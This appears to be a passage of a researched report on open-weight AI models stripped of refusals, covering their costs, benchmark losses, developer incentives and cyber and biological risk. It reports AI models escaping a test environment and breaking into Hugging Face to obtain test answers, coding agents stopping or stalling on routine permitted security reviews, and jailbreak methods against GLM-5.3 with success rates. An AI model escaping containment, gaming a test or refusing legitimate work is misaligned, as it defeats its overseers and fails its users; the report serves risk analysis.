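A paid service removes that obstacle too. Venice, the company that commissioned an unrestricted model from a well-known modifier, offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. 10a Labs lists one of Venice's unrestricted text models at $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 English words). A version for role-play costs $0.50.

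The commissioned model has 24 billion weights and is based on one from Mistral AI. Venice reports that the model refuses 2.2% of the requests in its tests. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 12 gigabytes of memory, so anyone with a good home graphics card can download a copy and run it without paying Venice. Venice's customers pay for convenience, and the free copies presumably also work as advertising. On GitHub, 77 projects use either Venice's service or this model, including ordinary chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of a chatbot sold to criminals.

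By 7 September, another start-up was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, which it marketed for testing the security of computer systems, according to Renascence's *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped* (2026). Fame Systems reports that the start-up runs the model itself and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. This protects its investment, because redistributors can't get the weights and give them away. Running the model also lets the start-up watch for abuse.

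Both businesses benefit from training they didn't pay for. Z.AI's licence allows commercial reuse, so the start-up can use Z.AI's model to compete with Z.AI.

Strong open-weight models are cheap enough to use that the user's time may matter more than the money. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as comparable closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In an Anthropic test described by Vonk, GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. The work took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

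The table below combines the four steps. It leaves out the costs to victims and defenders because the people who make or run the model bear none of them.

| Step | Who pays | Recent figure | Why they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original | Developer | Roughly $10 million in computing for the main training run, estimated from the model card for *GLM-5* | To attract investors and paying customers |
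| Removing refusals | Modifier, or a company that commissions the work | About $4,400 for GLM-5.3, or an estimated $1,200 for an experienced team (Vonk) | Objections to the developer's limits, interest in the technique, or money |
| Storage and downloads | Host | 442,064 recorded downloads of GLM-5.3; cost not public | To bring in users for its paid services |
| Running the model | User, directly or through a paid service | $0.20 per million tokens of input for an unrestricted Venice model (10a Labs); $1.40 for the original GLM-5.3 (APXML) | To use the model, or to resell access at a profit |

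Unrestricted models are so plentiful mainly because modifying a model costs far less than training one (first two rows of the table). Someone with a few thousand dollars can modify a model that cost millions to train, with no agreement beyond the licence from the company that trained it.

### What the model loses

Removing refusals could also damage the model's other abilities, leaving the user with a lower-quality model. For abliteration, the measured losses are mostly small.

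Anthropic found no drop in GLM-5.3's score on science questions after removing its refusals. An abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, also scored close to the original on standard multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. People had downloaded that copy about 216,000 times by the time of the comparison.

| Test | Original | Abliterated copy | Change in percentage points |
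|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.4% | 83.8% | −0.7 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 84.6% | 84.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.5% | 77.1% | −1.4 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.3% | 34.5% | −5.8 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.3% | 51.4% | −6.9 |

A change of less than one point on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, could be partly chance. The losses on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions such as the belief that a juice fast removes toxins from the body, are harder to attribute to chance. On the version with one correct answer, the abliterated copy answered 47 fewer of the 817 questions correctly.

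Arditi and colleagues saw the same drop on TruthfulQA in 2024. This may be because rejecting a popular myth has something in common with refusing a request, so weakening one weakens the other, or because abliteration makes a model more agreeable in general. Someone who uses such a model for medical or legal questions may get more false answers, stated confidently, without noticing any other change.

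Some of the loss may come from careless work. The person who made the Qwen copy describes it as a crude proof of concept, and a more careful version might do better. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of performance on long tasks such as writing software, where small errors can build up over many steps. The start-up that sells the modified GLM-5.3 reports high scores on coding and security tests, but it chose those tests itself and has a commercial interest in the results.

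## Why do developers rarely publish unrestricted versions themselves?

Many people have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A developer could release one with little extra work, since laboratories already make helpful-only models for their own tests. Developers rarely do so, probably because they would get much of the blame for any misuse and few of the benefits.

### Who wants a model that refuses less

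Security work is the clearest case of safeguards blocking legitimate use. Analysts who study attacks have to read malicious code and sometimes write it, and a model often can't distinguish defenders from attackers by the text of their requests. SC Media quotes Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, who still uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

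Safety researchers want models without refusals so that they can measure the worst a system could do, or simulate people who behave badly. Novelists want them for writing about murder and sex. Other users object in principle to a company deciding what they may ask.

Some people need an open-weight model for privacy, because they want to keep medical or legal documents off other people's computers. The original model is usually enough for this. They need an unrestricted one only if the original refuses to work with the documents.

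### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events.

Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, so the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left their network. With the model's help, they reconstructed the attack and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

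Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had reduced the models' refusals to measure their hacking ability. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. In this case, refusals slowed the defenders, while the attacking models refused less often than the versions OpenAI sells.

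People drew different lessons from it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American companies were only making themselves less competitive by limiting tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face was more careful, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turned that advice into a practical guide for security teams.

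Andrew Ng, an AI educator, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He asked two coding agents, one running Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to do a routine security check of his team's own open-source software. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

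Both accounts come from people with something to promote. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Ng's team used the product it was reviewing to run the second review. Still, Krell describes the same problem, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) links it to strong safeguards that produce more false alarms. The problem looks real, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

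Hugging Face and Ng used models that Z.AI and Moonshot AI had released to the public, and these refused little enough to be usable for their work. Neither reports using an unrestricted model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had rated GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The two cases are therefore good evidence of demand for capable models that refuse less and run in-house, but weaker evidence that defenders need models with no refusals.

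### The argument from incentives

The usual explanation for why developers leave this demand to others has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefits of an unrestricted release are spread over many users, and most of them pay the developer nothing.
2. If someone misuses the model, the blame falls on the company that published it under its own name.
3. Modifiers will make an unrestricted version anyway.
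4. A developer therefore does better by publishing a model with refusals and letting someone else remove them.

This is an inference from what developers stand to gain and lose. No developer seems to have explained its decision this way in public.

### How much a developer could gain

An unrestricted version would probably add little to what companies already gain from an ordinary open release. Zixuan Li, Z.AI's director of product, has explained that Chinese companies publish weights to contribute to research and to win acceptance overseas (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). In Sokhansanj's 2025 study, thousands of modified repositories together had only slightly more downloads than one popular Qwen model with its safeguards in place. Business customers, who pay for the hosted service, presumably also prefer a supplier whose name doesn't appear in stories about bomb-making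 instructions.

Companies that sell unrestricted access, such as Venice and the start-up with the modified GLM-5.3, collect a good part of the benefit. The premise therefore fits large developers with a broad range of customers much better than small companies that serve a niche.

Developers also publish many base models, which were never trained to refuse requests. These releases attract much less criticism, perhaps because base models are awkward to use and because the developer hasn't visibly removed any safeguards.

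### Who gets the blame

The US government has already intervened when American companies' safeguards seemed too weak. Forlini reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. An American developer that published a comparable model with no refusals could expect a response at least as severe.

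The same pressure may help explain why commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests a month later. A company may see blocking some legitimate requests as less harmful to its business than a single jailbreak that could close off its market.

The argument also holds only if publishing a model with refusals protects its developer. Z.AI's experience suggests that this protection is only partial, because critics can still hold a developer responsible for what other people are able to do to its model. GLM-5.3 refused most clearly harmful requests as published, but Fasano and colleagues criticised Z.AI by name for releasing it "without meaningful safeguards", because simple techniques defeated the ones it had.

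Modifiers are much harder to blame than developers because many use account names that reveal little about who they are. Criticism tends to go to whoever is publicly identifiable and has a press office. For example, Stokel-Walker lists several such accounts in an article on models that could help with cyberattacks, but the headline names Hugging Face, the company that stores the files.

Most of this criticism concerns what might happen. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is only modestly reassuring, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It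 found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems. If a stranger had run a downloaded model on a rented server, there would have been no such company to come forward.

A developer may get some of the blame for an unrestricted version of its model even if someone else made it, but it will get more if it removed the refusals itself, because it can't point to someone else who did. That difference may also matter in court.

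### Whether modifiers supply the same thing

Modifiers work fast, as they did in altering GLM-5.3. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Lambert called the spread of very strong cyber capabilities "inevitable" in a post that TraeAI quotes.

However, the versions that modifiers supply are slightly worse than those a developer could release. Abliteration tends to make a model less truthful, and it is less predictable on the very largest models. A developer could train a version that never learned to refuse, which would not need abliteration. An official release would also reach the many companies that would hesitate to run a file from an anonymous account.

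A better and more trusted unrestricted version would help criminals as well as security teams. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everybody.

When a developer withholds an official unrestricted version, it probably prevents some harm and disadvantages legitimate users to some extent, because the versions that modifiers make are imperfect replacements. If they were perfect replacements, withholding the official version would neither prevent harm nor disadvantage legitimate users, and the developer would gain only a better reputation.

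This makes it hard to tell what motivates developers. A company that cares only about its reputation and a company that wants to prevent misuse would both publish a model with refusals. They might differ more in how much they spend on making the refusals hard to remove, since that work is less visible to the public.

### Does criticism cost a developer anything?

Z.AI is the best available test, because it has had both unusual commercial success and criticism from prominent sources.

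| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Z.AI's shares begin trading in Hong Kong |
| 16 June | Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2 |
| Late June | The shares are up more than 2,000% since January |
| 8 July | CAISI rates GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed" |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights; the shares fall 3.6% |
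| 17 August | OpenAI's president warns about open-weight models with strong cyber skills |
| 25 August | Z.AI publishes the GLM-5.3 weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities |
| 29 September | Anthropic criticises the release |

A rise of 2,000% means that the shares were worth 21 times their starting price. The rise came before all of the criticism in the table, so it isn't evidence that investors don't care about weak safeguards. KrASIA connects it with GLM-5.2 coming closer to the leading American models in coding and similar tasks, so investors were probably paying for ability and may not have thought about refusals.

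The 3.6% fall is no more informative. It came three days before the OpenAI warning, and a single day's movement could easily reflect the wider market or overly high expectations. A fairer test would compare Z.AI's shares with those of similar Chinese companies in the days around each criticism. Even then, a share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it leaves out harm to other people unless investors expect the company to pay for it.

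Customers may also discount warnings that come from competitors, although those warnings can still be right. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap open-weight models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page when he warned that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

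Assessments by CAISI, which doesn't sell models, are partly good publicity for Z.AI. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. A security team looking for a model to run in-house might well take these findings as a recommendation.

### Do developers change their plans?

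Z.AI announced the delay to GLM-5.3 along with the model, before Brockman posted his warning, so the delay wasn't a response to him. In a statement that TraeAI reproduces, the company gave "clear dual-use risks" as the reason. Anxiety about Kimi K3 earlier in the summer may have influenced the company, though there is no direct evidence of it. Z.AI had promised the weights in about two weeks and published them after 11 days, so Brockman's warning didn't lengthen the delay either.

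Moonshot AI came under heavier pressure in the days before it released the Kimi K3 weights. Uren reports that a White House official accused the company of covertly training on the output of American models, and that the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July, as planned. The accusation was about copying, so the episode doesn't show how the company would react to complaints about safety.

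The clearest cases of developers changing their release plans involve government action on closed models. The June export controls temporarily stopped Anthropic from distributing two models. There seems to be no well-documented case of public criticism alone changing an open-weight release. Private decisions would be hard to detect, though, because a company that quietly drops a model has little reason to announce it.

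### Vetted access

A company can meet some of the legitimate demand for less restricted models without publishing one. It can instead offer vetted access, where only users whose identity and purpose it has checked can use the model. The model stays on the company's own computers, so staff can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI runs programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

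According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Uren describes the users of Glasswing and Daybreak as top-tier security firms and researchers. After the July attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber and encouraged other defenders to apply, but didn't specify in its announcement who qualifies or who pays for the checks.

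The cost of checking applicants affects small users most. Suppose verifying one applicant takes two hours of staff time and costs $100. That is trivial for a security firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI, but it would use up five months of revenue from a novelist who pays $20 a month. If the company bears the cost, it will favour large customers, and if it charges applicants, it will put off students and volunteers. Either way, a free unrestricted model with no application form will still appeal to the people this excludes.

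Another weakness is that companies may not have access when they need it. Even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, joined OpenAI's programme only after it had needed help. A small firm that discovers an intruder at the weekend can't wait for approval.

These programmes don't meet every need. They are for cybersecurity, so they don't help a crime writer. Permission to send data to another company's computers does little for someone who wants privacy, and Hugging Face would have lost that privacy, one of the two advantages it found in GLM-5.2. People who object to companies setting the rules are unlikely to be satisfied if a company decides whether they qualify.

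People outside the programmes can still benefit, because a repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the update. The repairs also create work for whoever maintains the software. In July, the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren says AI tools probably found them, though that is unconfirmed.

Vetted access may be most useful for giving defenders a head start before attackers get similar models, which was Anthropic's aim with Mythos Preview. Less than five months after Anthropic announced that model, the weights of GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities, were public. Z.AI ran its own trusted access scheme for GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions, according to KrASIA, but it could no longer check who was using them once the weights were public.

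### Helpful-only access for outside researchers

Safety researchers often want a laboratory's helpful-only model or a close equivalent. Without one, a researcher who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to do the task or was trained to refuse it.

Government testers seem to have the best access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when American and British institutes evaluated Kimi K3 in July, their comparison included leading closed models with their safeguards off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also chose two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and promised that they would publish the terms of the work along with their findings.

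Academic and independent researchers without such a relationship have fewer options, but open-weight models give them much of the access they lack. Arditi and colleagues needed to look inside models and alter them, so they used open ones. The lead author had no institutional backing at the time. Such a researcher can make or download an unrestricted model without asking permission, but can't get unrestricted versions of the best closed models.

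Laboratories have reason to be cautious, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company had designed to be highly isolated. Lending a similar model to dozens of universities would create more places where this could happen. Giving universities remote access to a model on the laboratory's own computers reduces that danger, but the laboratory then has to pay for supervision and still decides who gets access.

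### What the people behind the technique think

Arditi, who helped discover the mechanism that abliteration exploits, told Stokel-Walker he feels "a bit torn" about the resulting models. His paper gives some support to both sides, since it exposed a weakness in safety training that developers needed to know about but also gave modifiers a cheap way to use it. One of its co-authors worked at Anthropic, which now criticises Z.AI for safeguards that are so easy to remove.

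The programmer who automated the removal of refusals has no such doubts. He calls safety training "censorship" and argues that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". "Censorship" better describes a model's refusal to discuss a political subject, which restricts what users can learn from it, than its refusal to write ransomware, which is closer to declining to help with a suspected crime.

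He also told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. The facts partly support him, since large laboratories keep such models for themselves and share less restricted ones mainly with established organisations. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has a narrower version of the same complaint. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini about the July attack. But requiring permission also lets a company turn criminals away, which it can no longer do once it publishes the model.

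## How much harm do these models add?

People committed fraud, wrote malware and looked up dangerous chemistry before anyone published an unrestricted model. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This is normally smaller than the total harm people do with the model, because some of them would have done the same harm without it.

An unrestricted model involves two releases, so there are two amounts to estimate. The developer publishes capable weights with refusals in place, and a modifier then publishes a version without them. Call the expected harm H₀ if neither of them publishes, H₁ if only the developer does, and H₂ if both do:

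harm added by the developer's release = H₁ − H₀

further harm added by the modifier's release = H₂ − H₁

Suppose 100 people want to break into company networks. Sixty could do it with a closed model, a search engine or their own skill. Thirty more could do it only with an open-weight model, by wording their requests carefully or removing the refusals themselves. The last ten need a version that someone else has already modified. The developer's release adds 30 attackers, and the modifier's adds ten. A developer who knows that someone will release a modified version within days should arguably count all 40 as added by its own release.

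Nobody seems to have measured these quantities directly. Most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do, and most of those tests are about hacking.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

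AISI used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. Some would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

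In the other test, a model had to break into a simulated company network by itself. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall from either a lack of hacking skill or an inability to keep a long task going. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

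CAISI, the American counterpart, reached nearly the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 in its July assessment. The two bodies then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. More recently, the research group Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on its index of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

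| Tester | Open-weight model | Result against closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Four months behind on short tasks, nearly seven on simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; the best American models averaged 28.5 |
| CAISI, in September, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | About four months behind |
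| Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months behind |

The gap gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the newest closed models before everyone has a model of the same strength. A four-month gap is short for this, since many organisations take longer to replace vulnerable software.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it.

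Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Vonk. A difference that small could easily be chance. On 100 further tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

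Anthropic also let one researcher use GLM-5.3 to search a popular browser for flaws for a day. The researcher spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it is useful to compare its findings with those of testers who have no competing product. CAISI's September assessment called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks but found it clearly weaker than the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test, compared with 44.4%.

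These results conflict less than they seem to. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used one it had announced on 7 April, about four and a half months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. If GLM-5.3 roughly matches that model, its lag is close to CAISI's estimate of four months.

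Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

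Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had often seen the original code in training and could compare the altered version with it from memory, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Tests on familiar code may therefore exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in a company's private software. Memory can't explain the discovery of the browser flaws in Anthropic's test, though, because nobody had known about them.

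### What removing the refusals adds

All these figures describe what the original models can do. Estimating H₂ − H₁, the harm a modifier adds, requires knowing how often refusals would have stopped someone.

Unmodified models seem to refuse few hacking tasks unless the request is plainly malicious. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without mentioning a malicious purpose. Kimi K3 also attempted everything in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. On tasks like these, abliteration would have no refusals to remove.

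When GLM-5.3 did refuse, Anthropic found three ways around it. It ran each variant 50 times in a simulated setting.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Whether it works on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the task is an authorised security exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Anthropic's service doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

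A person whose cover story fails can try again. If attempts were independent, three in a row would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.36³). They probably aren't fully independent, but someone who can reword the request should succeed more often than the 64% rate for a single attempt. A skilled hacker therefore gains some reliability from a ready-made unrestricted version and saves the few thousand dollars that abliteration costs, but neither advantage seems likely to determine whether an attack happens.

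The gain is greater for people who ask for something obviously harmful and don't know how to disguise it, because abliteration removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals of such requests. A ready-made version is also useful to someone building a criminal service, like the malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, because customers don't have to disguise their requests.

The GLM-5.3 results shouldn't be generalized to all unrestricted models, because most of the repositories in the 10a Labs collection hold much smaller models, which none of these tests covered. A model with eight billion weights won't break into a browser, but it may still write thousands of fraudulent messages. There seems to be no good measurement of how much fraud such models have added.

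### What criminals could use instead

Closed models can also help criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man who wasn't especially skilled but broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research, a security group, obtained his working files and found that he often gave vague instructions and let the model fill in the rest. He told the models he was doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

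For this man, the marginal risk of an open-weight model would have been close to zero. But closed models may have become harder to misuse since then. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models. If closed models now block more attackers than they used to, the same open-weight models add more risk than before.

That evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products, but criminals can also use other companies' closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fair comparison would set unrestricted open-weight models against the capable closed model with the weakest safeguards, though that model's owner can still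 block a jailbreak after learning of it.

The published lag of four to seven months also doesn't account for safeguards. CAISI tested the strongest American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Criminals normally can't get those versions, and some of the most capable models are available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore be more capable than any closed model a criminal can use for crime.

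Privacy is another advantage. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes organised cybercrime as a market of specialists in which no single task is the bottleneck. A private model could help with many of those tasks at once, without a company monitoring its use. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude because it could see what they typed, which it couldn't do if they ran their own model on a rented server.

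A search engine is only a partial substitute for a model in hacking, because it supplies information and an attacker also needs labour. Building an exploit can take hours of testing and correcting code. People can do this work, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Models like GLM-5.3 mainly make this work cheaper and reduce the skill it requires. None of the tests described here included a group with only a search engine, so they can't show how much more a person could do with a model.

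### The October 2026 dispute

In early October, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. By contrast, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

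Then, within a few weeks, researchers disclosed many critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Some people called the month "Black October", and The Wall Street Journal reported that the teams who respond to attacks were strained. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he isn't a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

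That month is weak evidence for either side. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it, often so that the software's makers could fix it, but it doesn't mean that anyone used the flaw. Defenders were also searching for flaws with closed models through programmes such as Project Glasswing, so the surge can't show what open-weight models contributed, let alone unrestricted ones. The quiet weeks before it were also weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

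An experiment that Epoch AI published on the same day shows how a flaw can still lead to an attack after it has been fixed. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so outsiders can often see a security fix before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to exploit that delay.

The model read Firefox's upcoming fixes, identified the flaws they repaired, and wrote a web page to exploit one of them in the version people were still using. In one attempt it could read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections blocked access to the user's files. It then added further stages until opening the page was enough to send a file to the attacker. For the most recent versions, this required a second flaw that was not yet public.

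The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so an attacker starting from nothing could spend well over $1,000. A similar effort against Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

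This is good evidence that an open-weight model can carry out serious attacks cheaply, but we can learn little from it about unrestricted models, because Epoch AI used the original GLM-5.3 and presented the task as a security exercise. No provider, including Z.AI, blocked the requests, so removing the model's refusals would have made no difference.

Lambert responds that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that several steps must succeed for harm to occur. That is true, but criminals who send phishing emails already know how to bring people to a web page. The experiment made the hardest step much cheaper without changing the others.

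### Has anyone traced an attack to an unrestricted model?

Investigators do not seem to have publicly traced any serious cyberattack to an unrestricted open-weight model. Two of the best-documented attacks involving AI involved closed models. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the man who attacked 14 companies used commercial services.

Someone had the records in both cases, but a careful criminal who runs a model privately leaves much less evidence, so the known cases probably overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models. The lack of attacks traced to open models is hard to interpret for the same reason, but it isn't a reason to assume that hidden ones exist.

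There seems to be no public evidence that an unrestricted model played any part in the suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Lambert mentions the case but cautions that cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of hacks, which makes them a poor indicator of new harm.

The clearest documented misuse of unrestricted models is of another kind: the role-play service that offered scenarios of child sexual abuse.

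### Biological misuse and violent extremism

In these areas, people mostly want information from a model, so a search engine is a closer substitute than it is for hacking. Refusals may also matter more, because a request for help with a pathogen is harder to pass off as routine work.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models in its tests, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

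These results measure how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave. CAISI counted relevant keywords in each answer but didn't check whether the answer was correct, so a confident, detailed answer would score well even if it was wrong. It also didn't test whether a person could carry out the work in a laboratory, which would take equipment and practical skill. The added risk of a biological attack could be small, but a successful attack could kill a very large number of people, so even a small increase in its probability could outweigh the harm from a great deal of ordinary fraud.

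The evidence on violent extremism has the same weakness. Tech Against Terrorism measured how readily models helped, which doesn't show that the help would be better than material already online. The claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about researching explosives is a single unverified anecdote. Extremists could also use a model to produce or translate propaganda in bulk. A search engine is little help with that, and even a small model might be good enough.

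### Who bears the external costs

The victims of an attack are harmed most directly. They may lose money or data, and they pay to repair their systems. In the Firefox experiment, a victim would only have had to open a web page to be attacked, and Firefox has about 200 million users.

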